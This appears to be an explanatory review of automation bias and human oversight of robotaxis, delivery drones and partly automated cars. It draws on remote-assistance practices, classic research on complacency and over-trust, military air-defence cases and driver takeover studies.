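# Automation bias and human oversight in autonomous vehicles and drones

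## The people who oversee automated cars and drones

Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. It matters for automated cars and drones because most of them still depend on a person whose job is to step in. This supervisor may sit behind the wheel or in an office on another continent. Supervisors differ a good deal in what they can see, what they can do about it and how long they have to act, and these differences limit what anyone can reasonably expect of them.

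Late one night in 2025, Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a robotaxi (a self-driving taxi) on the way home from a friend's birthday party. He woke to Los Angeles firefighters opening the door to ask if he was all right. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) reports his case and those of other riders who fell asleep.

On a trip like that nobody is driving, and for most of it nobody may be watching. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had more than 3,000 cars in February 2026 and about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any one time, according to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026). The agents sit in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. When a car sends a question, whichever qualified agent is free answers it and then returns to the pool, rather than following a particular car. Some questions are about how to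 get around an obstacle, and others are as simple as whether anyone is in the car.

Zipline, which delivers by drone in the Dallas area, reports a median flight time of three minutes (Zipline, 2026). Its competitor Wing, owned by Alphabet, also delivers there. *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery* (Blanks) describes office-based pilots who each oversee many drones across a whole service area. The pilots have no joystick and no live video from the drones' cameras. If a drone needs moving on its charging pad, a ground worker moves it.

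### Who must watch, by level of automation

The engineering body SAE publishes the scale usually used to say who is responsible for watching an automated car. It runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) summarises the scale, and only the middle levels matter much here.

Level 2 is partial automation. The car steers and controls its speed, but the human is still the driver and must watch the road the whole time. Tesla's Autopilot and the feature it sells to private owners as "Full Self-Driving" are both Level 2. At Level 3, drivers may stop watching while the system drives, but must take over when the car signals them to. A Level 4 car is a driverless vehicle. It drives itself within set conditions, and nobody on board has to watch.

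The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which draws on replies from seven companies in early 2026, found that all seven rely on remote staff to help their cars through situations the software cannot resolve. Kahn and colleagues write that Levels 4 and 5 never require human intervention, which is fair as a definition but misleading as a description of the industry. The SAE scale specifies who is driving but covers little about who responds when a car requests help.

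### What each supervisor sees and can do

The driver of a partly automated car has the best view and the fullest control of anyone on the list, with the road and dashboard alerts in sight and the wheel and brake within reach, but may have little time to act. The transfer of control from the car to the driver is called a takeover. At Level 2, the driver often has to begin one without any prompt, and the time available depends on how close the hazard is. At 65 mph, a car covers about 29 metres a second, so the driver has roughly three and a half seconds to notice that the car is not slowing for a stopped truck 100 metres ahead and to respond. A Level 3 driver should get a request to take over first, but may be looking at something else when it comes.

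An on-board safety driver has the same controls and the same few seconds to react as an ordinary driver, but is paid to be there and is testing a system that the company eventually wants to run with nobody in the seat. Waymo turned to safety drivers in November 2026, after California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways. The ban came after several cars entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*, reported that the company then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets and continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

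Remote assistance is a much narrower job. The assistant gives advice or confirmation, and the car keeps control of the driving. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, assistants can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and can view the car's planned next move. At Motional, they get feeds from the exterior cameras and sensors but nothing from inside the cabin. Assistants may classify a scene, suggest a path or approve one that the car has proposed. They cannot steer or brake, and the companies insist that the car will reject advice it assesses as unsafe.

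Waymo gives a median one-way transmission delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. A car doing 30 mph travels two metres in the first interval and a little over three in the second. The assistant adds a longer delay, because they have to look at the scene and form a view. Waymo says the whole exchange, from question to advice, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. That is far too slow to prevent a collision, and the company says its requests to agents are not meant for that. Assistants are useful for judging where the car should go next. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, goes further and requires that a truck stay safe even if no assistant replies, for example by pulling off the freeway.

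Remote driving means directly controlling a car's steering and speed from a distance, and delay matters much more here. Most of the seven companies rule it out. Tesla allows it as a last resort, according to its letter. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it no faster than 10 mph. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of just 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph a car moves about 1.3 metres in that time, which partly explains Tesla's cap. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. A specially trained agent can prompt a stopped car to move out of a lane on a fast road and onto the shoulder at 2 mph, using fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

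The most familiar kind of drone operator stands outdoors with a controller, watches a single aircraft and flies it by hand or stands ready to do so. Like the Level 2 driver, this person has as long to respond as the hazard allows. American rules for small drones limit each pilot to one aircraft at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver.

Overseeing many aircraft is a different job, and the best account of it is *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), which reports a simulator experiment that Oregon State University ran with Wing. Wing's pilots sat in front of two monitors. The left showed the active drones and a text weather report. The right showed nearby crewed aircraft, tracked by the position signals they broadcast, and a mock communications channel. The simulated area around Dallas and Fort Worth measured 37 miles by 20.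 Depending on the trial, each pilot was responsible for either 25 to 30 drones in the air or 80 to 100.

Pilots had to spot crewed aircraft, judge whether they were heading towards the drones, and pause operations if necessary or if the weather worsened. These tasks don't require reactions as fast as a driver's. When the experimenters introduced two crewed aircraft within ten minutes, each stayed on the display for at least four minutes, and pilots knew roughly when the next weather report was due. Workload did not differ significantly between the smaller and larger fleets. That is encouraging for Wing, which supplied the simulator and has an interest in larger fleets, but the test covered the kinds of events pilots meet on an ordinary shift.

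### In the loop and on the loop

People discussing automation often promise "a human in the loop", which strictly means that the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. A human "on the loop" has less control, because the system acts unless the person stops it.

Motional's letter gives a clear example of a person in the loop. A car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point stops, sends its proposed plan to an agent in Las Vegas, and waits for the agent to approve the plan or suggest another. The car can still stay stopped if it detects something in its path. The Level 2 driver, the safety driver and the Wing pilot are on the loop. Wing's drones continue their deliveries unless the pilot pauses them.

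Waymo's agents fit neither description well. The car asks for help but keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. No one is watching the car in order to stop it, either. Zoox uses the phrase more loosely still, saying its staff are not "in the loop" until a car requests help. A vehicle that a company describes as having human oversight may therefore behave no differently when the human is absent.

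### Automation bias, complacency, trust and perceived safety

Kahn and colleagues divide automation bias errors into two types. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no warning. They count the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, as an example. The system did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. A commission error is a wrong action taken on the system's advice, as when a remote assistant approves a bad path because the car proposed it.

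Complacency is a matter of how often a person looks. It means checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate warrants. Shortly before the 2016 crash Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tried Autopilot for himself and admitted in an email that he had grown so comfortable with it that he missed exits while absorbed in messages and calls. The definition has an awkward feature, which is that it depends on the real failure rate, and a driver seldom knows that number. A few hundred uneventful miles feel like proof of reliability and are very weak evidence of it. (Why people drift into over-reliance even when they know better is a separate matter, with a long research history.)

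Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the system. It is well calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is, but people can trust a system too much or too little. Kahn and colleagues also discuss AEGIS, a US Navy weapons system, where a bias against the automation caused the harm.

Finally, perceived safety is how safe people feel, which can differ from what crash figures show. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Nusca that people want such cars to be "magnitudes safer" than humans. During a ride, passengers notice the empty driver's seat and whether the car brakes smoothly, but they can't perceive the lower crash rate.

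### How many vehicles there are to watch

These services have grown beyond small trials. Waymo provided more than 400,000 paid trips a week in February 2026 and, according to Nusca, more than half a million by November. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that state data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September, or about 357,000 a week, which gives some support to the company's count.

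Drone delivery is smaller, and most of the figures come from the operators. In July 2026 Zipline (2026) reported more than 2.5 million deliveries since it began, one million of them in the previous year, with about 70% of its flights now in the United States. Wing had made well over a million deliveries and was planning, with the retailer Walmart, to serve nearly 20 American markets, according to sUAS News' *Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery service* (2026). Amazon flew from 11 sites in seven states in August. It aims to reach 500 US cities and towns by the end of the year, according to ABC News' *Amazon will expand drone delivery to 500 US cities and towns* (2026). Federal investigations followed when one Amazon drone struck a crane in Arizona and another snapped an internet cable in Texas, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon really, really wants to make drone deliveries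 normal* (2026).

Zipline (2026) and the ride-hailing company Uber intend to make one million deliveries a day, as many as Zipline made in the whole previous year, though they give no date. As a rough estimate, if flights averaged three minutes and were spread evenly around the clock, about 2,100 drones would be in the air at any moment. At 100 drones per pilot, the top of the range in the Oregon State experiment, 21 people could watch them all. At 25 per pilot, it would take more than 80. Demand bunches around mealtimes, so the real numbers would be higher. A high ratio would be worth a lot of money to any company that got regulators to accept it. American rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight were still under government review at the start of December 2026, with a legal deadline of 7 December, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

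### What the human is for

The obvious reason to keep a person involved is to catch the machine's errors. Whether people in each of these roles do so has to be tested, and they can also introduce errors. According to Markey's office, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car acted on that information even though the company says its cars can reject bad advice.

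Another reason is reassurance, but it is far from clear that the human provides it. A passenger who learns that someone in an office can help might relax, or might wonder why the car needs help. Markey's office concludes from the use of remote staff that the cars may be less autonomous than advertised, and all seven companies have added to that suspicion by refusing to disclose how often their staff step in. Reimer thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about the limits of their cars.

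Someone also has to be held responsible when a system fails. Kahn and colleagues observe that Americans usually blame the driver for a crash but often blame the software when the car is automated. The remote assistant in the school bus case had less control than a Level 2 driver, who has a wheel and a brake pedal. The assistant had a screen and a few seconds to answer, and the car did not have to follow the answer. It is hard to say how to divide the blame between the assistant and the company that designed the job.

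## Why people over-rely on automation

Jon McNeill, the Tesla president who missed exits while absorbed in his messages, knew he was misusing Autopilot. Kahn and colleagues report that he called it "not a recommended use" in the same email. So over-reliance can't come only from not knowing the rules. Psychologists and engineers were studying over-reliance decades before anyone sold a self-driving feature, mostly in process plants and cockpits. They found that people stop checking things that never seem to be wrong and get worse at jobs they no longer practise.

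### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Checking an automated system takes effort every time but helps only when the system is wrong. If a car makes one serious mistake every 10,000 miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year will encounter about one a year. In the thousands of glances at the road in between, the driver will see nothing that the car isn't already handling, and so can look less often for months without consequence.

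*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants with some examples from aircraft, describes how designers who think of operators as unreliable automate everything they can. The operators keep the tasks the designers could not automate, and must also monitor the automation. A company installs a controller because it does the work better than a person, then asks a person to make sure it is working properly. If the controller processes more information than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

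That argument applies less to drivers than to some remote assistants. A driver can see that the car is heading for a stopped truck without following its calculations. A remote assistant with a few seconds to approve a path is closer to Bainbridge's operator, because the car has already processed far more sensor data than the assistant can take in.

Even a supervisor who can see everything has to stay attentive, and people miss more rare events the longer they watch for them. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Citing experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. The half-hour figure may not apply to driving, because more happens on a road than on an instrument panel, but the car's mistakes can be just as rare as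 faults in a well-run plant.

The obvious remedies have their own problems. Some plants made operators log readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken.

Most supervisors also have other things to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate subjects. It found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They have to neglect something, and they naturally choose the task the machine seems to be handling. On this account, complacency has more to do with how people ration their attention than with laziness.

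Multitasking can't fully explain automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found the bias in people with only one task, such as reading scans for signs of cancer. Lyell and Coiera thought that the difficulty of checking mattered more than the number of tasks. The harder it is to verify a machine's output, the more likely people are to accept it.

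### Losing skill and awareness

When operators have to step in, they may have lost the ability to do it well. Bainbridge described how an experienced operator moves a process to a new level with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. The ability to judge how much to adjust, and when, fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the process like a beginner after taking over. People also usually take over because something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual.

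Automation has made flying much safer, but Kahn and colleagues worry that it has also left airline pilots with fewer chances to handle complicated situations by hand. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of 1983 relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills. Drivers who learn on cars that do most of the steering may have a similar gap in their skills, but it is too early to know.

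Regaining awareness of a situation takes time. Operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They formed predictions about what would happen next and what they might need to do, which are more useful than a list of current readings. Someone who has to take over at once, such as a driver with three or four seconds to react to a stopped truck, must act without these predictions.

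Automation can also hide a developing fault. A controller that keeps compensating for a problem holds the readings steady until it can no longer compensate, and the operator then has to take over when the problem is at its worst. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. She also concluded that the most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training, which would reduce the savings for a company that automated to spend less on people.

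### Missed events and wrong instructions

In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka began to measure how often automation leads people into error. In a 1992 study by Mosier and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, pilots in a simulator dealt with an engine fire. An automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of the pilots did so. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

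Skitka reports five further studies for NASA in *Automation*. The first tested whether people miss events because they have an automated aid or would have missed them anyway. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed points on a map, and responded when any of several gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

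Students faced 100 events over about an hour, some with an aid that prompted them and some without. The aid failed to give a prompt for six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. These misses are omission errors, and because both groups faced the same events, the difference must come from having the aid.

In six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. These commission errors are more striking than the omissions because the correct information was on the same screen and the students knew it was reliable.

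The aid still improved the overall score. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They made about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how much harm each error does. In a game every event counts equally, but on the road the harm from missing one truck would outweigh the benefit of staying in lane many times.

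Skitka's second study tested some remedies on 144 students, 48 of them working alone and the rest in pairs. Adding a second person, adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions, and telling people in training that they must verify the instructions made no significant difference to either kind of error. Students who had the two kinds of error explained to them in advance made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else. This is a problem for any rule that relies on making supervisors aware of automation bias, which the EU's AI Act mentions by name.

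One reason for the difference may be that people can become suspicious of a wrong instruction, but when an aid fails to announce an event, nothing on the screen shows them when to check.

### A mental shortcut or too much trust

There are two competing explanations for these errors. Mosier and Skitka favoured the idea that people use the machine's output as a shortcut. Thinking takes effort, so people rely on an alert, or the lack of one, instead of checking for themselves. The other explanation is that people trust the machine more than they should. Parasuraman and Manzey emphasised attention, but they still traced both complacency and automation bias to over-trust.

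The explanations predict different behaviour when the evidence against the machine is in plain view. Someone taking a shortcut never looks at it, while someone who trusts the machine too much may look and still follow the machine. Skitka tested this with written scenarios in which 70 students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer indicated a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fire in the other. They made 18 choices, and each time the experimenters told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On average the students favoured neither source. They mostly chose the more reliable one, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. Another 69 students, given a similar scenario about a car with an overheating engine, also showed no overall preference.

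Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check, rather than because they check and then dismiss what they find. That is plausible, but questionnaires are weak evidence for it. The scenarios gave students the conflicting evidence and exact reliability figures, which real supervisors rarely have.

The students' opinions of the aid in the first experiment also don't fit simple over-trust well. They relied on it too much even though they underrated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events correctly when the true figure was 94%. Other answers are more consistent with over-trust. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation with commission errors was fairly strong, at 0.66. According to the published correlations, students who estimated that the aid gave more wrong instructions made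 fewer errors, although Skitka concludes the opposite from the same figures.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that each explanation is right about different cases. They call it weak automation bias when a person follows the machine without consulting readily available contrary evidence, and strong automation bias when the person has seen that evidence and follows the machine anyway. Their example of the strong form is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts abandoned their own view for the AI's. This improved 29 estimates and worsened 38, so the experts replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in about 7% of all estimates. Time pressure did not make these mistakes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

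One could reasonably object to calling this bias, because an expert who is unsure may be sensible to defer to a system that has usually been right, and 29 of the changes were improvements. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that good calibration depends on how reliable the system is, which a person's lack of confidence does not change. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system has little data on applicants with irregular incomes, but defers to it about such an applicant anyway. That officer does seem to be at fault, but it is less clear that the pathologists were, unless they had some way to tell which advice was bad.

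A trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues gives firmer evidence for the strong form, because many players acted against their own judgment when advice was labelled as coming from an AI. Players first judged from a partner's record how likely the partner was to cooperate. Among those who thought it very unlikely, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those who received AI-labelled advice to cooperate. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

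*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) is the broadest recent survey, covering 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants in total. Romeo and Conti found support for some of the older work on trust and attention but concluded that these two factors don't fully explain over-reliance. Professional expertise, knowledge of AI and the effort needed to verify an answer also affect how much people over-rely. Explanations of the AI's reasoning often made people happier with the system without making their decisions more accurate, and could reinforce misplaced trust among less experienced staff. Getting people to put more effort into verification was more promising. The review is mainly about professional decisions in fields such as healthcare and law, where people usually have more than a few seconds to decide. It also treats complacency and automation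 bias as interchangeable, so it provides little evidence about which explanation of over-reliance fits which error.

Why people over-rely on automation may depend on how easily they can reach evidence that contradicts it. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in Skitka's earlier work, belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted obedience when all the relevant information was easy to access, but attention mattered more than belief when the information took effort to find. If this holds for vehicles, a driver who has stopped watching the road has mainly an attention problem, and correcting the driver's opinion of the car will do little to help. Trust should matter more for a remote assistant who can see the scene and the car's proposed path on one screen.

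### When a more reliable system does more harm

Suppose a system fails f times per mile and the supervisor catches a share d of the failures. If every uncaught failure does the same amount of harm, harm per mile is proportional to f(1 − d). Improving the system lowers f, but it may also lower d, because supervisors who see fewer failures check less.

A more reliable system can cause more harm if its supervisor becomes less attentive. Suppose a system fails 1,000 times per million miles and its supervisor catches 99% of the failures, leaving 10 uncaught. Engineers then cut the failure rate to 100 per million miles, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only 80%, leaving 20 uncaught. With these percentages, the number of uncaught failures doubles whatever the starting failure rate.

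Harm falls only if d stays above 0.90. At exactly 0.90, there are a tenth as many failures, but the supervisor misses ten times the share of them, so harm is unchanged. More generally, a system that fails k times less often reduces harm as long as the share of failures the supervisor misses grows by less than a factor of k.

Better automation can backfire only where people were supervising very well beforehand or where the improvement is modest. If the supervisor originally caught only 80% of failures, harm started at 0.2f, and a tenfold improvement would reduce it to 0.1f at most, even if the supervisor fell asleep. If the supervisor originally caught 99%, any improvement of more than a hundredfold lowers harm whatever the supervisor does. The danger is in the middle range, where the system is reliable enough that people stop paying attention but still fails often enough to need supervision.

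The numbers are invented, and the formula is incomplete. The failures that remain after an improvement may be stranger than the ones engineers fixed, and so harder for even an attentive person to catch.

How closely drivers monitor automatic emergency braking can depend on how sensitive it is. In *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?*, Fu and colleagues (2020) put 48 people in a driving simulator with automatic braking. The system missed hazards for some drivers, worked perfectly for others, and also braked for nonexistent hazards for the rest. Fu and colleagues describe the cars as Level 3, but the drivers had to monitor the system for failures, so their job was more like supervising partial automation. Drivers were more vigilant with the less sensitive braking and performed better when a potentially fatal failure came. More automation made drivers perform significantly worse, whether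 the braking missed hazards or reacted to false ones.

The experiment compared drivers' behaviour in a failure, not total harm over many miles, so it does not show that carmakers should make automatic brakes less sensitive. Less sensitive brakes miss more hazards, and drivers' extra vigilance would have to make up for those misses before anyone was safer. The experiment also does not show how well drivers supervise real cars on real roads. Bainbridge had already considered adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, but rejected the idea because operators would stop trusting the system.

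### How organisations shape reliance

People also learn from their employer how far to rely on a machine. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track incoming aircraft and missiles by radar, and both can work with a person in the loop or in an automatic mode with a person only on the loop. The technology is similar, but the two services taught their people to use it very differently.

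Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics of the training said that it drilled routines at the expense of judgement, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews confidence in it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In some of the friendly-fire incidents that year, the system was not in automatic mode, so an operator had to confirm the engagement, and the operator confirmed it against a target that the system had misidentified.

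According to Jovchevski and colleagues, investigators found that the operators had already noticed errors on some of their displays. That looks like the strong form of automation bias, although crews who expected a missile attack had little time to act on their doubts. A 2005 Defense Science Board review blamed a chain of human and machine failures, including displays and software poorly suited to the mission.

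The Navy kept people more involved. Several trained sailors help identify targets on AEGIS, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning. Yet three years earlier, in July 1988, the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Later analysis found that AEGIS had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The crew was fighting Iranian ships at the time and had received intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend.

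Kahn and colleagues treat the *Vincennes* as a case of bias against automation, but the evidence for that is thinner than the evidence about Patriot. The manual they quote dates from three years after the shootdown, so it can't show what the crew had learned. The crew may also have misread the display under stress rather than distrusted it. A handful of disasters also can't show which service's approach is safer, particularly when the two systems face different threats. Still, the comparison makes it hard to attribute over-reliance to the machine alone. When a robotaxi company decides how many seconds an assistant should spend on a request, or how often to praise quick answers, it makes the same sort of choice the Army did.

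### Rejecting a machine that is right

Researchers use the term "disuse" for the failure to use a system that would do better than manual methods. Algorithm aversion is the related habit of avoiding or overriding an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it performs better than human judgement overall. Jovchevski and colleagues complain that researchers who attribute automation bias to over-trust hardly ever mention the opposite tendency.

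Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She thought skill and status were part of the reason, since monitoring is dull and gives people no chance to practise the work they take pride in. She also cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help than without it. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

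Efforts to correct people's distrust of automation can lead them to trust it too much. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, people trusted an automated aid more once they had heard why it might make mistakes, even though the experimenters had told them it made twice as many errors as they did.

The f(1 − d) example assumes that the supervisor never makes things worse. Suppose a car fails once every 10,000 miles and its driver catches 99% of the failures. That leaves one uncaught failure per million miles. If the driver also overrides the car when it is right, and once every 500,000 miles this does as much harm as an uncaught failure, the overrides add two harmful events per million miles, twice as many as the failures the driver misses.

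## How well drivers supervise partly automated cars

It is hard to measure what share of a car's failures real drivers catch. Serious failures are rare, and when a driver brakes in time, there is usually no record of whether the car would have braked anyway. Researchers therefore study this indirectly, by timing people as they take back control in simulators, filming volunteers who drive the cars for weeks, and comparing the crash records of cars with and without partial automation.

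### From noticing to steady control

A driver takes over from partial automation in several stages. Suppose the car is closing on a stopped truck and has not slowed. The driver must first notice that something is wrong, either from an alert or from the road itself, and a driver who is reading a phone needs an extra moment to look up. The driver then has to work out what is ahead, how fast the gap is closing and whether the next lane is free before moving hands and feet to the wheel and pedals. Finally, the driver must steady the car, which can take longer than all the earlier stages combined.

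Most published takeover times end when the driver first touches the controls. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the interval between a takeover request or hazard and the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average was 2.72 seconds. A car travelling at 70 mph, the British motorway limit, covers 85 metres in that time.

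Average takeover times in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown and were probably in no hurry. Drivers take longer when they have more time, partly because they check their mirrors and adjust their posture, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. Other delays are less benign. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds on average. Drivers were also about a second slower at their first takeover than at their second. Most of the experiments tested each person under more than one condition, so many of the measured takeovers were not a driver's first, as they would be for someone whose own car has never failed before.

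For partial automation, even 2.72 seconds may be optimistic. Only 34 of the 520 averages Zhang and colleagues used came from drivers who got no request to take over, a common situation at Level 2. Experimenters also left out drivers who never reacted. As Zhang and colleagues point out, crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who is asleep, so a carmaker can't use an average to determine how much warning is safe.

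*The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which a simulated car followed another at 35 to 38 mph and then began to follow too closely without announcing the change. In half the trials, a text warning told the driver to brake when the cars were less than five seconds from colliding, and in the rest the driver had to notice the problem unaided. The probability of a collision was 6% with a warning and as high as 52% without one, according to *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems*, a UC Davis summary of the same project.

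The simulated car was Level 3, but when a Level 3 car fails silently, its driver has to notice the failure without a warning, as a Level 2 driver must. The 52% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often real drivers crash, because volunteers went through the failure four times in one session and had just practised responding to a warning. The researchers also had to discard faulty runs, so the 2026 analysis covers only 50 of the 72 participants, all aged between 19 and 39. These limitations cast less doubt on the size of the gap between the two conditions.

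### After the first touch

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) at the University of Leeds analysed 37 experienced drivers on a simulated three-lane motorway at 70 mph, and kept taking measurements after the drivers regained control. The automation switched off every six minutes on one drive, and on another whenever the driver had looked away from the road ahead for ten seconds.

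For roughly the first ten seconds after the automation switched off, drivers made few steering corrections. Corrections then increased sharply, the car wandered more in its lane, and the steering did not settle until 35 to 40 seconds after the switch-off. Merat and colleagues put the lag before drivers really resumed control at 10 to 15 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 1.25 km in 40 seconds. Measuring only the time until drivers first touch the controls would miss nearly all of this delay.

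The 40 seconds that Merat and colleagues reported is how long steering takes to look normal again when the driver has no reason to rush. In the minute they analysed, the bends were gentle and nothing on the road demanded a response. A driver could still dodge a truck sooner than that, though perhaps clumsily. They also concluded that drivers recovered better when they could predict the switch-off. Drivers' gaze was steadier in the predictable drive, which supports this, but the difference in lane-keeping between the two drives was not statistically significant. In any case, real failures don't come at predictable six-minute intervals.

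A fast first response can be a sign of a poor takeover. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with little time responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering too hard. A driver who grabs the wheel within a second but swerves into an occupied lane would still score well on takeover time.

*A passenger could improve safety for drivers in semi-autonomous cars* (RAC Foundation, 2024) describes a University of Nottingham study that again found poor control after drivers took over. Seventeen motorists, each with a front-seat passenger, made several trips in a simulated Level 3 car that drove itself on motorways. The passengers encouraged drivers to watch the road, stopped them from napping and helped them decide when to take over. But they also watched films and played online chess with the drivers, and more than once a pair became so absorbed that they missed their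 exit.

None of this help carried over into the driving itself. In the ten seconds after taking back control, every driver's handling was generally poor, with erratic braking and acceleration and wavering in the lane. The researchers suspected that some drivers exaggerated their movements to show the passenger they were in charge. Since all 17 drivers had a passenger, the study couldn't measure how much worse they would have been at staying alert alone. The results suggest that alertness and control are partly separate problems, because a passenger can help a driver notice things and look up but can't restore the driver's feel for the car.

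### A month with the car

Simulator studies time drivers' responses from the moment the automation fails. Researchers have to observe drivers on ordinary trips to learn what state they are in when a failure occurs. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by the insurance industry, has done this with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

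*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes a study of ten people who drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation, for four weeks. By the end, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the system as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS originally published smaller figures but corrected them after finding errors in the video coding. Drivers may rarely have taken both hands off the wheel at the start, so even a 17-fold increase could reflect a small number of instances.

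The same cars also had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance but leaves steering to the driver. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) found that drivers using cruise control alone were no more disengaged than when driving manually, and sometimes less. Having to steer seems to keep drivers engaged, although few of them used cruise control by itself once they were familiar with Pilot Assist.

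Two later studies appear in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). One put 29 more people in the Volvo. Software updates during the three years of data collection split them into three groups, and all three ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Two of the groups became more distracted as the month went on. The third group's distraction stayed about the same, at over 30% of the time they used Pilot Assist. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), gives the group sizes as ten, ten and nine. With so few people in each, the differences between groups may be due to a couple of individuals, so the greater distraction with Pilot Assist than without it, which all three groups showed, is better evidence.

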